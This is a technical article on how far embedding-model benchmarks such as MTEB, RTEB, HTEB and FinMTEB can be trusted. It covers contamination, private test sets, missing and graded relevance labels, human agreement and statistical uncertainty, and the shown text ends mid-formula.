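If a developer tries ten equally good versions and publishes the highest score, that score will be about 0.8 points too high by chance, or about 1.3 points with a hundred versions. None of this gain carries over to a customer's documents. In practice, the versions also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is likely to be better than average. If the true differences are as large as the accidental ones, about half of its lead will carry over.

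Only a test that the developer has never used would reveal this kind of selection. The selection would not show up in a search of the training data or in an honest declaration. The effect is small compared with the difference between a good and a bad model, but as large as many of the gaps near the top of a leaderboard.

Developers can also tailor the system around a model to a benchmark. A mild form is writing a separate prompt for each dataset, which probably raised KaLM-Embedding's published BEIR score. *Ingot-8B-R3* goes further by adding a router to an existing model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The router picks an instruction for each task and activates specialist components. Its developer reports a mean of 75.98 on version 2 of the English MTEB. Because the routing method is proprietary, buyers can't inspect how it would treat a kind of text that MTEB lacks, and the benchmark score doesn't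 show this either.

### MTEB's zero-shot score

The MTEB leaderboard shows a figure called the zero-shot score, which Chung and colleagues define as

$$z=1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here *n*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ is the number of the benchmark's datasets that the model trained on, and *n*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the number of datasets in the benchmark. A model that trained on none of them has a zero-shot score of 100%. Chung and colleagues give the example of e5-mistral-7b-instruct, which has a zero-shot score of 95% on version 2 of the English benchmark. That corresponds to training on two of the 41 datasets (1 − 2/41 = 0.951). The model also does well on the rest, which they take as a sign of strong generalisation.

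The zero-shot percentage is coarse because it only counts datasets. It does not reflect how much a model learned from each one or which leaderboard columns they affect. Suppose a model trained on two of the ten retrieval datasets and gained 10 points on each. Its overall mean would rise by only 0.5 points, but its retrieval mean, the column that matters for search, would rise by 2. The leaderboard would still show 95%, even though the model had trained on a fifth of the retrieval datasets.

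The zero-shot score also depends on what developers report about their training data. MTEB's maintainers encourage disclosure, but a developer who leaves a dataset off the list gets a higher score. Because *n*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ covers only the benchmark's own datasets, training on synthetic data that imitates them may not affect the score. Selecting models by their leaderboard results doesn't change it either.

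An early version of the leaderboard made the incentive worse. By default, it showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% and models with unknown training data. This hid a model if its developer declared training on even one of the 41 datasets, but not if the developer declared nothing. Users complained that this penalised transparency, and the maintainers replaced the filter with a more granular display.

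Chung and colleagues also plotted average scores against zero-shot scores on the older English benchmark. They report that the highest-ranking models reached the top by training on benchmark tasks, and that some models with lower averages might do better on unfamiliar data. The plot can't show how much of the leaders' advantage comes from that training, because a developer with the resources to gather every available training set may also have a larger model and better methods.

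A low zero-shot score is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's average, but a high one is a much weaker reason to trust it. The same caution applies to comparisons that filter models by declared training data, including the ranking experiments by Gjorgjevikj and colleagues.

### RTEB and its private datasets

A more direct check is to test models on data their developers have never had. MTEB's maintainers tried this with RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, which they launched in beta on 1 October 2025. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) lists 20 open datasets and 13 private ones. Most come from law, finance, healthcare or programming. For each private dataset the maintainers published a description, some statistics and a few sample queries with their documents, and they ran the tests themselves. (A footnote in the post describes the zero-shot score as the proportion of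 the benchmark that a model *has* trained on, which is the reverse of the definition in *Maintaining MTEB*.)

A large drop from the open to the private datasets would suggest overfitting, meaning that a model had adapted to the public tests at the expense of general ability. According to the launch post, some models already showed a notable drop.

In January 2026 Octen published both scores for 18 models. The table lists the nine models that scored highest on the public datasets, plus two other models. Scores are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100, and ranks are out of 18.

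| Model | Public | Private | Difference | Public rank | Private rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-8B | 79.53 | 81.57 | +2.04 | 1 | 2 |
| Octen-4B | 77.47 | 79.42 | +1.95 | 2 | 6 |
| MoD-Embedding | 76.42 | 79.00 | +2.58 | 3 | 7 |
| voyage-3-large | 74.34 | 82.77 | +8.43 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.10 | 78.38 | +5.28 | 5 | 8 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 72.18 | 80.75 | +8.57 | 6 | 4 |
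| voyage-3.5 | 71.39 | 81.02 | +9.63 | 7 | 3 |
| jina-embeddings-v4 | 66.52 | 76.64 | +10.12 | 8 | 9 |
| Cohere-embed-v4.0 | 65.34 | 79.43 | +14.09 | 9 | 5 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 58.05 | 66.91 | +8.86 | 12 | 17 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 50.90 | 70.91 | +20.01 | 18 | 12 |

All 18 models scored higher on the private datasets than on the public ones, by 10.4 points on average, so the private datasets must have been easier. In two of the private legal collections, for example, the query is just the title of the document to find. Comparing a model's public and private scores therefore can't show whether it overfit, so the models have to be compared with one another.

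The public scores predicted the private ranking fairly well overall, with a rank correlation (rho) of 0.83. The nine best models on the public datasets were also the nine best on the private ones, but within those nine, rho was only 0.27. Octen-8B, the public leader, scored 1.2 points lower than voyage-3-large on the private data. The public scores were therefore more useful for finding a good model than for identifying the best of the top nine. The public and private datasets cover the same fields, so this was an easier test than predicting performance in a new field.

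Differences between models shrink on the private datasets. In a straight-line fit across the 18 models, each additional public point corresponds to about 0.54 private points. Octen-8B leads Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 6.4 points on the public datasets and 3.2 on the private ones, which is close to what the line predicts, so there is no sign here that its advantage over that model is confined to the public tests. NV-Embed-v2 falls furthest below the line, by 4.3 points. This could be due to overfitting, but it could also be because the model is mainly English. One commenter on the launch post noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private data, and others pointed out that RTEB is multilingual.

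Private data can also reveal differences that public scores miss. stephantul compared small static models, which give each word piece a fixed vector regardless of context. Two multilingual ones were practically tied on MTEB, at 47.23 and 47.24. One had been trained to imitate a larger model and the other on a large set of sentence pairs. They scored 23.2 and 24.5 on RTEB's public datasets and 36.6 and 43.7 on its private ones, so the gap grew from 1.3 points to 7.1. This went against stephantul's expectation that the imitating model would do better on new data. However, this is only one pair of weak models, and most buyers would choose neither for search.

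The finished datasets were private, but much of the text in them came from public sources. One finance dataset was a reworked version of TAT-QA, a public collection of questions about financial tables and text. Another combined FiQA, which is part of BEIR, with other material. The programming questions in Japanese came from a public challenge, and the French and Japanese legal texts came from open government sources. A model could therefore have been trained on much of this material without anyone breaking a rule. Another problem is that testing a model available only through its developer's online service requires sending the private queries and documents to that developer's servers.

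### Why the private scores disappeared

Octen objected that some leaderboard participants had access to the private datasets and others did not. It argued in issue 3902 of the MTEB code repository and in its January post that people who can see the test may tune their models to it, even unintentionally. As evidence, it cited models whose advantage was concentrated in the private datasets, though its post did not name them.

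The maintainers foresaw part of this problem and promised in the launch post not to publish models trained on the private datasets and to test on them only through public channels. That promise does not rule out subtler influences, such as knowing which kinds of query to prepare for. One of the launch post's authors belongs to both the RTEB organisation and Voyage AI, according to their Hugging Face profile. Voyage AI's two models rank first and third on the private data. The affiliation shows how unequal access could arise, but it is not evidence that Voyage AI used the data to improve its models.

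The scores could support a suspicion about either Voyage AI or Octen, but only weakly. The two Voyage models are 2.7 and 2.5 points above the fitted line, so they did better on the private datasets than their public scores would predict. Cohere-embed-v4.0 and e5-mistral are further above it, by 4.2 and 3.6 points. Octen's two models are 1.3 and 2.4 points below the line, as one would expect if Octen had fitted them to the public datasets.

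According to Octen, core members of MTEB acknowledged the structural advantage. In early 2026, MTEB changed the leaderboard's code to hide the private column and rank models on the public datasets alone. A comment in the code gives issue 3902 as the reason and describes the removal as temporary, and a note on the leaderboard refers readers to an announcement in issue 3934. At the end of November 2026, MTEB still described the private column as "temporarily removed" on its *RTEB Multilingual* page and still invited developers to submit results on the private tasks.

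Since the change, the "Mean (Task)" column has shown the mean over public datasets only. It used to cover public and private datasets, with the private ones making up about 45% of it. Octen-8B led voyage-3-large by 2.3 points under the old definition, and the same results give it a lead of 5.2 under the new one. Cohere-embed-v4.0 falls from 71.7 to 65.3, although the model did not change. Comparing an RTEB figure from 2025 with one from later in 2026 therefore requires checking which mean each one is.

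RTEB rankings now depend entirely on datasets whose documents, queries and relevance labels are public. NVIDIA, for example, claims state-of-the-art performance for *Nemotron-3-Embed-8B-BF16* on the multilingual leaderboard as of 16 July 2026, after the private column was removed. The model may well be very good, and RTEB's specialist datasets make the result more relevant to a bank or a hospital than a BEIR average would be. But the score could be inflated in any of the ways that RTEB's private datasets were supposed to expose.

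### Rewriting the test

Researchers can also keep the public datasets but change their wording. A model that has adapted to a benchmark's exact texts should then lose some of its advantage. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) used the language model Gemma 3 27B to rewrite the texts of 32 datasets each time they ran the test. They used eight kinds of rewriting and repeated each test three times. They tested eleven embedding models in English and nine on the multilingual tests, with four models included in both groups.

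Rewriting the texts lowered scores by an average of 8.4 points on the English datasets and by about 2 on the multilingual ones. Much of the English drop came from translating the texts into other languages, which is irrelevant to a company whose documents and queries are all in English. Without the translations, scores fell by 4.6 points on the English datasets and 2.7 on the multilingual ones. Frank and Afli also tested three families of models at several sizes on the English datasets, and in most cases scores fell by around five points regardless of model size.

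The models' ranking also changed. In the English tests, NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth, and F2LLM-v2-4B rose from second to first. Frank and Afli measured the agreement between the original and new rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The table gives the average tau across datasets.

| What changes | How the language model rewrites the texts | Tau, English | Tau, multilingual |
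|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and style | Paraphrases them, translates them into another language and back, or switches between formal and informal style | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Length | Expands them, summarises them, or does both in turn | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Language | Translates them all into one language, or each into a different one | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| All eight kinds | | 0.56 | 0.76 |

A tau of 0.56 means that about 78% of model pairs kept their order. When only wording and style changed, about 87% did. The rankings from repeated runs were more similar to one another than to the original ranking, so random variation in the rewriting is not the main cause of the reordering.

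These drops may overstate how much contamination inflated the original scores, because the rewritten texts may be harder or the rewriting may have damaged them. Frank and Afli checked for damage by collecting 4,800 human ratings of English examples. On a scale of 1 to 5, raters gave an average of 4.1 for making the intended change while preserving the meaning and 4.4 for fluency. The distance a text's vector moved correlated only weakly with how well raters thought the rewriting had preserved its meaning (around −0.2 for most kinds of rewriting). Bad rewriting therefore explains only a small part of the movement.

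Even a good rewrite can make the original labels slightly wrong. In a smaller study, people rated the similarity of sentence pairs from one STS dataset from 0 to 5, before and after rewriting. For paraphrases, 88% of the ratings changed by no more than one point, but the average change was 0.65. Some of that change is ordinary inconsistency between ratings, but the rest would lower even a perfect model's score, because the benchmark still uses the old labels. Frank and Afli did not run this check on their retrieval datasets, where a summary might omit the detail that made a document relevant.

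The models' order changed, so the new texts were harder for some models than for others. This is not yet evidence of contamination, because uneven difficulty can have other causes. An English-only model will do poorly on a Finnish text whether or not it was trained on the original, and a model made for short passages may do poorly on expanded ones. NV-Embed-v2 fell to fourth place in a ranking that includes the translated texts, so the fall may be partly a language effect, like its low rank on RTEB's private data.

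Frank and Afli also restricted the comparison to pairs of models and datasets that MTEB's records mark as zero-shot, which separates the two explanations better. If training on a dataset had inflated the original scores, the drop should be smaller for these pairs. The average drop was 8.8 points on the English datasets and 2.1 on the multilingual ones, almost the same as for all pairs. Known training overlap therefore does not explain the drops. Undeclared training might still contribute, since MTEB's records depend on the same declarations as the zero-shot score.

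HTEB is best read as a test of robustness, which matters to a buyer in its own right because real users will word their queries differently from those in a benchmark. It may favour embedding models that trained on a lot of machine-written text, because a language model writes the new texts and these may resemble that training data. When Frank and Afli repeated part of the English test with a different language model, Qwen3-8B, the overall disruption was broadly similar, although changes of length had less effect. For practical use, they recommend a much smaller check than the full benchmark, consisting of paraphrasing and either expansion or summarisation, with translation added only if the system must handle several languages.

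## Telling real differences between models from labelling errors and chance

When one model scores two points higher than another on a benchmark that neither was trained on, it may be the better model. It may also have retrieved more of the documents that annotators happened to label, or the choice of queries may have favoured it by chance. Adding queries reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for missing labels that put one kind of model at a disadvantage.

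### Documents nobody labelled

Even TREC-COVID's 66,336 labels cover less than 1% of its almost 8.6 million possible query-document pairs. Organisers usually decide what to label by pooling: they run several existing search systems and ask annotators to judge only the top results from each. The scoring software then treats every unjudged document as irrelevant.

A model therefore loses points for finding a good document outside the pool. If a query has one labelled answer, and a model ranks an equally good unlabelled document first and the labelled one second, its nDCG@10 is 0.63 instead of 1. The models most at risk are those that work least like the pooled systems, which in BEIR often matched keywords. Thakur and colleagues note in the BEIR paper that the candidates for BioASQ came from term matching. Seven of the eight methods that gathered tweets for Signal-1M also relied on shared words.

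To measure the effect on TREC-COVID, they calculated each system's Hole@10, the share of its top ten results that have no label. They then labelled the 980 unlabelled query-document pairs themselves, without knowing which system had retrieved each document, and rescored the systems.

| System | Hole@10 | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + cross-encoder | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.3 |
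| docT5query | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.1 |
| ColBERT | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 | 5.8 |
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 | 1.2 |
| ANCE | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 | 8.1 |
| SPARTA | 12.4% | 0.538 | 0.624 | 8.6 |
| TAS-B | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 | 7.4 |
| DeepCT | 19.4% | 0.406 | 0.472 | 6.6 |
| DPR | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 | 11.3 |

The top model stayed the same, but ANCE rose from fifth to joint second and, having been level with BM25, was now 6.7 points ahead of it. TAS-B gained slightly less than ANCE, although more than twice as many of its results had been unlabelled, so more of its unlabelled results must have been irrelevant. A high Hole@10 suggests that a score is unreliable, but it doesn't show how much too low the score is.

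TREC-COVID has more labels per query than any other BEIR dataset. SciFact has about one per query, so its labels could easily miss other relevant documents. Elastic's *Evaluating search relevance part 1* found 96 pairs of duplicate documents in ArguAna with only one copy marked relevant, and correcting this raised nDCG@10 by about 1% in relative terms. The AILA legal datasets have the opposite error, with some irrelevant pairs labelled as relevant.

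### Touché 2020 with new labels

BM25's clearest win in BEIR was on Touché-2020, where neural models scored below it for years while they overtook it elsewhere. In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) found that both the models and the data contributed to the gap.

The documents come from debating websites, and many of them contain no argument. For the query "Should social security be privatized?", the top result from the dense model DRAGON+ had a matching title, but its body was only the word "Pass". Of TAS-B's top ten results, 52% were texts of under 20 words that were not labelled relevant, compared with 0.8% for BM25.

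The researchers first removed all titles and every text shorter than 20 words, about a fifth of the collection. For every model, more than half of the top ten results still had no label. The researchers then hired annotators with debating experience, who judged another 1,064 pairs and found 78% of them relevant.

| Model | Original nDCG@10 | Original Hole@10 | After cleaning | After cleaning and new labels |
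|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.367 | 61.6% | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 0.339 | 60.2% | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 0.272 | 66.3% | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 0.249 | 69.2% | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 0.205 | 71.4% | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 0.162 | 77.8% | 0.306 | 0.682 |

BM25 still came first. Its lead over TAS-B halved, from 20.5 points to 10.3, but its lead over the best neural model grew from 2.8 points to 6.7, because cleaning helped BM25 too. The order of the five neural models changed a great deal (rho was only 0.3 between the first column and the last), so although the original scores ranked BM25 correctly, they were close to useless for choosing among the neural models.

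Part of the neural models' weakness on Touché-2020 is real. Repeating a document's text should not make it less relevant, and when Thakur and colleagues joined copies of a document end to end, BM25's scores met this condition in 99.6% of cases and TAS-B's in 35.2%. A company whose collection is full of one-line replies and near-empty notes has data like the uncleaned Touché-2020, so the original warning about short texts applies to it. The cleaned benchmark tests argument retrieval better, but it is a worse test of how models handle such texts.

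### When a model scores higher than people do

A score of 100 on an MTEB dataset means perfect agreement with its labels, which may be impossible or undesirable if the labels are doubtful. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) therefore had people do the same tasks as the models. They used samples of 20 to 50 items from 16 MTEB datasets, which made 26 tests with each language version counted separately. People averaged 77.6 and would have ranked fourth against the 13 embedding models, the best of which averaged 80.1.

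In the table below, the best model is the one with the highest average for that task type and set of languages, so it varies from cell to cell.

| Task type | People, all languages | Best model, all languages | People, English | Best model, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 79.1 | 80.3 | 70.3 | 87.1 |
| Clustering | 68.1 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 85.1 |
| Reranking | 88.3 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
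| STS | 76.5 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 88.5 |

People beat every model on only four of the 26 tests, none of them in English. They scored 95.0 on Arabic sentiment, where the best model scored 77.5, and 67.5 on Arabic STS, where the best model scored 40.9. These are probably real weaknesses in the models, although only one person took each non-English test.

Two people did each English test. On a dataset of social media posts sorted into six emotions, they chose the same label for only 52% of posts. Their kappa was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the dataset's labels are hard to defend. For example, one post is labelled "joy" although its writer feels cheated because they support the family while their partner spends hours gaming. People scored 45.8 on this dataset and the best model scored 75.4.

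On a clustering dataset of scientific preprints, the two annotators' groupings agreed no better than chance, since a paper on audio-visual learning, for example, could reasonably go with computer vision, audio processing or machine learning. People scored 49.2 on this dataset and the best model scored 84.6. In the Russian part of STS22, some pairs are labelled as identical in meaning although one text contains much more information than the other. Some of the texts also include page numbers and advertisements left over from web pages.

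A model can score above human agreement by learning the labellers' habits. In classification, for example, the classifier trained on a dataset's labelled examples can learn patterns that someone new to the dataset would not guess or accept. This advantage is of little use to a buyer whose own staff would label the texts differently, but it can make up much of a model's lead. Jasper beats e5-mistral-7b-instruct by 17 points in English classification, and 7 of those points come from the emotion dataset.

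El Assadi and colleagues go too far when they say that models do best relative to people precisely where people agree least. Models had their largest leads, of 29 to 35 points, on datasets where agreement ranged from none to moderate. But they also led by 7 to 14 points on the four English reranking datasets, where agreement was fairly strong (correlations of 0.64 to 0.85). The models may be better at that task than two people without special training. All the annotators were co-authors of the paper and men aged 20 to 35, so other people might agree more or less than they did.

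One recommendation is to concentrate on datasets with high agreement between human annotators. Their labels would be more trustworthy, but the models' scores could be too close to show which models are better. On News21, the reranking dataset with the highest agreement, 12 of the 13 models scored between 97.8 and 100.

Annotators can disagree often without much effect on how systems rank. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had eight retrieval researchers relabel a heavily used set of 43 web-search queries from 2019. The new annotators often read a query differently. For a query asking whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in Paris, one accepted pages that only placed the airport near the city, while another wanted travel details. The order of the search systems still hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of about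 0.9 between the old and new rankings. Disagreements over individual documents largely cancel out across queries when they are unrelated to which system found the document. Missing labels don't cancel out in this way, because they mostly affect systems unlike those whose results were pooled for labelling.

Rankings do sometimes change substantially with the annotators. *NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian Portuguese retrieval dataset, compares rankings of 15 systems under different annotators' labels and finds that one annotator's labels moved the third-best system to ninth. Parry and colleagues also saw some rerankers based on large language models change places considerably. They then ranked documents by the new annotators' average grades and scored that ranking with the original labels, which gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81. The best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80, so further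 gains on those queries may only mean a closer fit to the original annotators' opinions.

### Yes-or-no labels and graded labels

Yes-or-no labels treat a page that fully answers a question the same as one that barely touches on it. Graded labels separate the two, and the nDCG formula widens the difference by giving grades 1, 2 and 3 values of 1, 3 and 7 before the discount for position.

Suppose a query has one excellent document (grade 3) and one marginal document (grade 1). Ranking the excellent one first gives a DCG of 7 + 0.631 = 7.631, the best possible. Ranking the marginal one first gives 1 + 7 × 0.631 = 5.417, so nDCG falls to 0.71. With yes-or-no labels, both orders have an nDCG of 1.

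Seven of BEIR's 18 datasets, including TREC-COVID and Touché-2020, already have graded labels, and the other 11 have yes-or-no labels. People find it harder to agree on finer grades. In the relabelling by Parry and colleagues, kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across groups of annotators with four grades, and from 0.31 to 0.44 after the researchers reduced the grades to two.

The best independent evidence on whether graded scoring changes the order of models comes from a competition in which systems ranked almost 14,000 job skills by relevance to a short text, usually a sentence from a job advertisement. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) compared graded and yes-or-no scoring on four of the competition's datasets. The two methods ranked the 154 submissions fairly similarly (rho = 0.72), but their rankings of the 12 best teams were almost unrelated (tau = 0.06). The winner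 under graded scoring came twelfth under yes-or-no scoring, and the yes-or-no winner came sixteenth under graded scoring.

The grades themselves may not have caused the change, because the comparison also switched metrics and filled in missing labels. The yes-or-no scores used mean average precision, which depends only on where the few human-labelled skills appear in the ranking. The graded scores used nDCG over the first 100 results, with a language model supplying grades for skills that nobody had labelled. Filling in these labels probably mattered a great deal, because the systems differed mainly in how many irrelevant skills they included in the top 100, from 9 for the winner to 79 for BM25. An example of such an error is suggesting "landscape analysis" for a sentence that uses "landscape" figuratively. The 12 best teams also finished within 4 points of one another, and small changes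 can reorder such close scores. Most entries were pipelines with rerankers, so the result may not apply to embedding models used alone.

ZeroEntropy's *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports a larger change on MTEB data, but ZeroEntropy sells embedding models and rerankers, and its own model benefited most. The company had three language models grade documents from 28 MTEB datasets on a scale from 0 to 10. Its model zembed-1 rose from eighth place to first, only 0.3 points ahead of second-placed voyage-4, and Microsoft's harrier-0.6b fell from second to eleventh. As in the skills competition, other things changed besides the grading. ZeroEntropy filled in missing labels by grading the top results of all 16 embedding models it tested, and it compared MTEB's retrieval ranking with an average that also included reranking and instruction datasets.

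Language models used as judges may also favour some embedding models. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues that if one system's output is treated as the truth, other systems are scored on how closely they resemble it. ZeroEntropy says that models trained on continuous relevance scores rise under its grading. This may be because they are better at ranking or because their training scores resemble the judges' scores.

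Machine-made labels usually rank systems much as human labels do. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite several studies with a tau above 0.85, but note that language models tend to give higher grades than people do. Some of that agreement comes from systems so weak that any judge would rank them last. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports a comparison of 75 systems in which tau fell from 0.89 to 0.84 when the 15 lowest-ranked systems were removed. One system scored 0.81 with machine labels and 0.63 with human ones. For a buyer choosing among strong models, a language model's grades are useful as a second opinion, preferably if none of the competing developers chose the judge.

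### How large a difference chance can produce

Even with perfect labels, a dataset contains only a sample of the queries that people might ask. To estimate how much the choice of queries matters, let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the two models' scores on query *i*, and let *d*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. The difference between the models' averages is then the mean of the *d*ᵢ. If the *n* queries are independent draws from the same population, the variance of that mean is

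$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}(d_i)=\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}$$

Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. In practice *σ*_d is unknown, so the standard deviation of the observed differences, *s*_d, takes its place:

$$\text{SE}(\bar d)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},\qquad s_d=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

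Using the same queries for both models makes the comparison more precise, because a query that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The variance of the differences is

$$\sigma_d^2=\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2r\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$$

where *r* is the correlation between the models' scores across queries. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and *r* is 0.65, *σ*_d is about 0.25. If each model had its own set of queries, *r* would be 0 and *σ*_d would be 0.42.

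RTEB datasets need at least 50 queries, according to Hugging Face. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the standard error with 50 queries is 0.25/√50 = 0.035, or about 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 7 points, so chance could plausibly explain a smaller lead. The table uses the same standard deviation for larger datasets.

| Dataset | Queries | Standard error, in points | Lead needed, in points |
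|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest allowed in RTEB | 50 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| SciFact | 300 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| FiQA | 648 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Natural Questions | 3,452 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Quora | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The standard deviation of 0.25 is an assumption. The difference in score between two versions of the same model may vary less from query to query. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error for 50 queries would be 2.1 points. Anyone with the per-query scores can calculate the actual standard deviation, but leaderboards usually show only averages.

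Under the same assumption, BM25's final lead of 6.7 points on Touché-2020's 49 queries is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. That threshold is too lenient for comparing all the models on a leaderboard, because ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and on average about two of them would pass it by chance.

The paired bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty without assuming that the mean difference follows a normal distribution. That is useful for small datasets, where two models may tie on most queries and differ greatly on a few. It works as follows:

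1. Draw *n* queries at random from the dataset's *n* queries, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the difference between the two models' averages on the drawn queries.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the differences.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of them as the confidence interval.

The bootstrap is "paired" because each resample uses both models' scores on the same queries. Veys and colleagues used this method to compare two ways of having a language model assign grades, with 280 human-graded examples and 10,000 resamples. When the model answered a series of yes-or-no questions, its grades were on average 0.125 grades closer to the human ones than when it gave a grade and a reason in one step. The interval for this difference ran from 0.046 to 0.204, which excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to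 explain it. Neither the bootstrap nor the standard error would reveal missing labels, because both are calculated from the same incomplete set.

### The error of an average over datasets

An average over several datasets has two different errors, depending on what a buyer wants to know. For example, in scores published by Kamalloo and colleagues, the dense model Contriever leads BM25 by an average of 1.9 points over BEIR's 18 datasets.

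One error concerns how the models would compare on new queries from the same 18 datasets. Each dataset *k* has its own standard error SEₖ, and for an unweighted average of *K* datasets these combine as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{queries}}=\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{SE}_k^2}$$

If we again assume a standard deviation of 0.25 on every dataset, this comes to about 0.4 points. Contriever's lead is more than four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which queries were chosen.

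The other error concerns how the models would compare on average over new datasets. Now each dataset counts as one observation, however many queries it has. Contriever's lead varies from 16.9 points on Natural Questions to −16.3 on Touché-2020, with a standard deviation *s*_K of 7.5 points, so

$$\text{SE}_{\text{datasets}}=\frac{s_K}{\sqrt K}=\frac{7.5}{\sqrt{18}}\approx1.8$$

The lead is now only about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to 5.6 points. Adding more queries to the same datasets would hardly narrow the interval. A bootstrap can also estimate this error, by drawing whole datasets at random and then queries within each. Touché-2020 has only 49 queries, but including it reduces Contriever's average lead from 3.0 points to 1.9.

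Contriever beats BM25 on 14 of the 18 datasets, which is stronger evidence that it usually does better than the average alone. But the datasets are not a random sample of search problems, and five of them use Wikipedia text, so they provide less independent evidence than 18 unrelated datasets would.

A buyer with one collection faces much more uncertainty than either standard error reflects, because a model's lead on a single new dataset can be far from its average lead. If Contriever's lead varied across new datasets as it does across BEIR's, and roughly followed a normal distribution, its 95% range on one dataset would be about −14 to 18 points.

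## Measuring whether a general ranking holds in a new domain: the case of finance

If a field has enough datasets of its own, researchers can check directly whether a general ranking holds there. Tang and Yang (2024) did this for finance in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*. They built FinMTEB, a collection of 64 financial datasets (35 English and 29 Chinese) with the same seven task types as the English MTEB. The texts include annual reports, earnings calls, news, consumer complaints and banking questions.

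The FinMTEB paper concluded that a model's MTEB performance is not correlated with its FinMTEB performance, but the average scores it published show a fairly strong relation. Most of the disagreement comes from how many models were compared and how close their scores were, which can affect any comparison of this kind.

### How to compare two rankings

1. Run the same models on both benchmarks, with the same versions and prompts.
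2. Compare like with like: retrieval with retrieval, or two averages that give each task type the same weight.
3. Compute the rank correlation (rho) and a confidence interval for it.
4. Repeat the calculation for the top models only, since a buyer will choose among those.
5. Compute the regret, and compare it with the average loss from picking a model at random.

A rough interval for rho comes from transforming it to a scale on which its error is close to normal:

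$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},\qquad \text{SE}(z)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here *n* is the number of models, and tanh converts the ends of the 95% interval for *z* back to correlations. The formula is crude for small *n*. It also treats the models as independent, although many share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

### Seven models on MTEB and FinMTEB

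The 2024 paper gives both averages for seven general-purpose models.

| Model | MTEB | FinMTEB | Change | MTEB rank | FinMTEB rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 | −8.58 | 1 | 2 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 67.16 | 59.98 | −7.18 | 2 | 4 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 66.63 | 64.75 | −1.88 | 3 | 1 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.23 | 58.95 | −5.28 | 4 | 5 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 | −0.90 | 5 | 3 |
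| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 | −4.75 | 6 | 6 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.53 | 54.31 | −2.22 | 7 | 7 |

Every model scores lower on FinMTEB, by 4.4 points on average. The squared rank differences are 1, 4, 4, 1, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 14, so

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times14}{7\times48}=0.75$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.96. The p-value is about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but this is hardly evidence that the benchmarks are unrelated.

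Choosing bge-en-icl, the top-ranked model on MTEB, gives a regret of 64.75 − 63.09 = 1.66 points. Picking one of the seven models at random would lose 5.1 points on average, so choosing by MTEB score avoids about two thirds of that loss. A buyer who couldn't run bge-en-icl and took the second-ranked model, gte-Qwen2-1.5B, would lose 4.8 points.

### Why the correlation falls among close competitors

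Suppose a model's score in the domain rises by *b* points for each benchmark point, plus or minus a deviation specific to that model. If benchmark scores have a standard deviation of *σ*ₓ and the deviations have one of *σ*ₑ, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is

$$r=\frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

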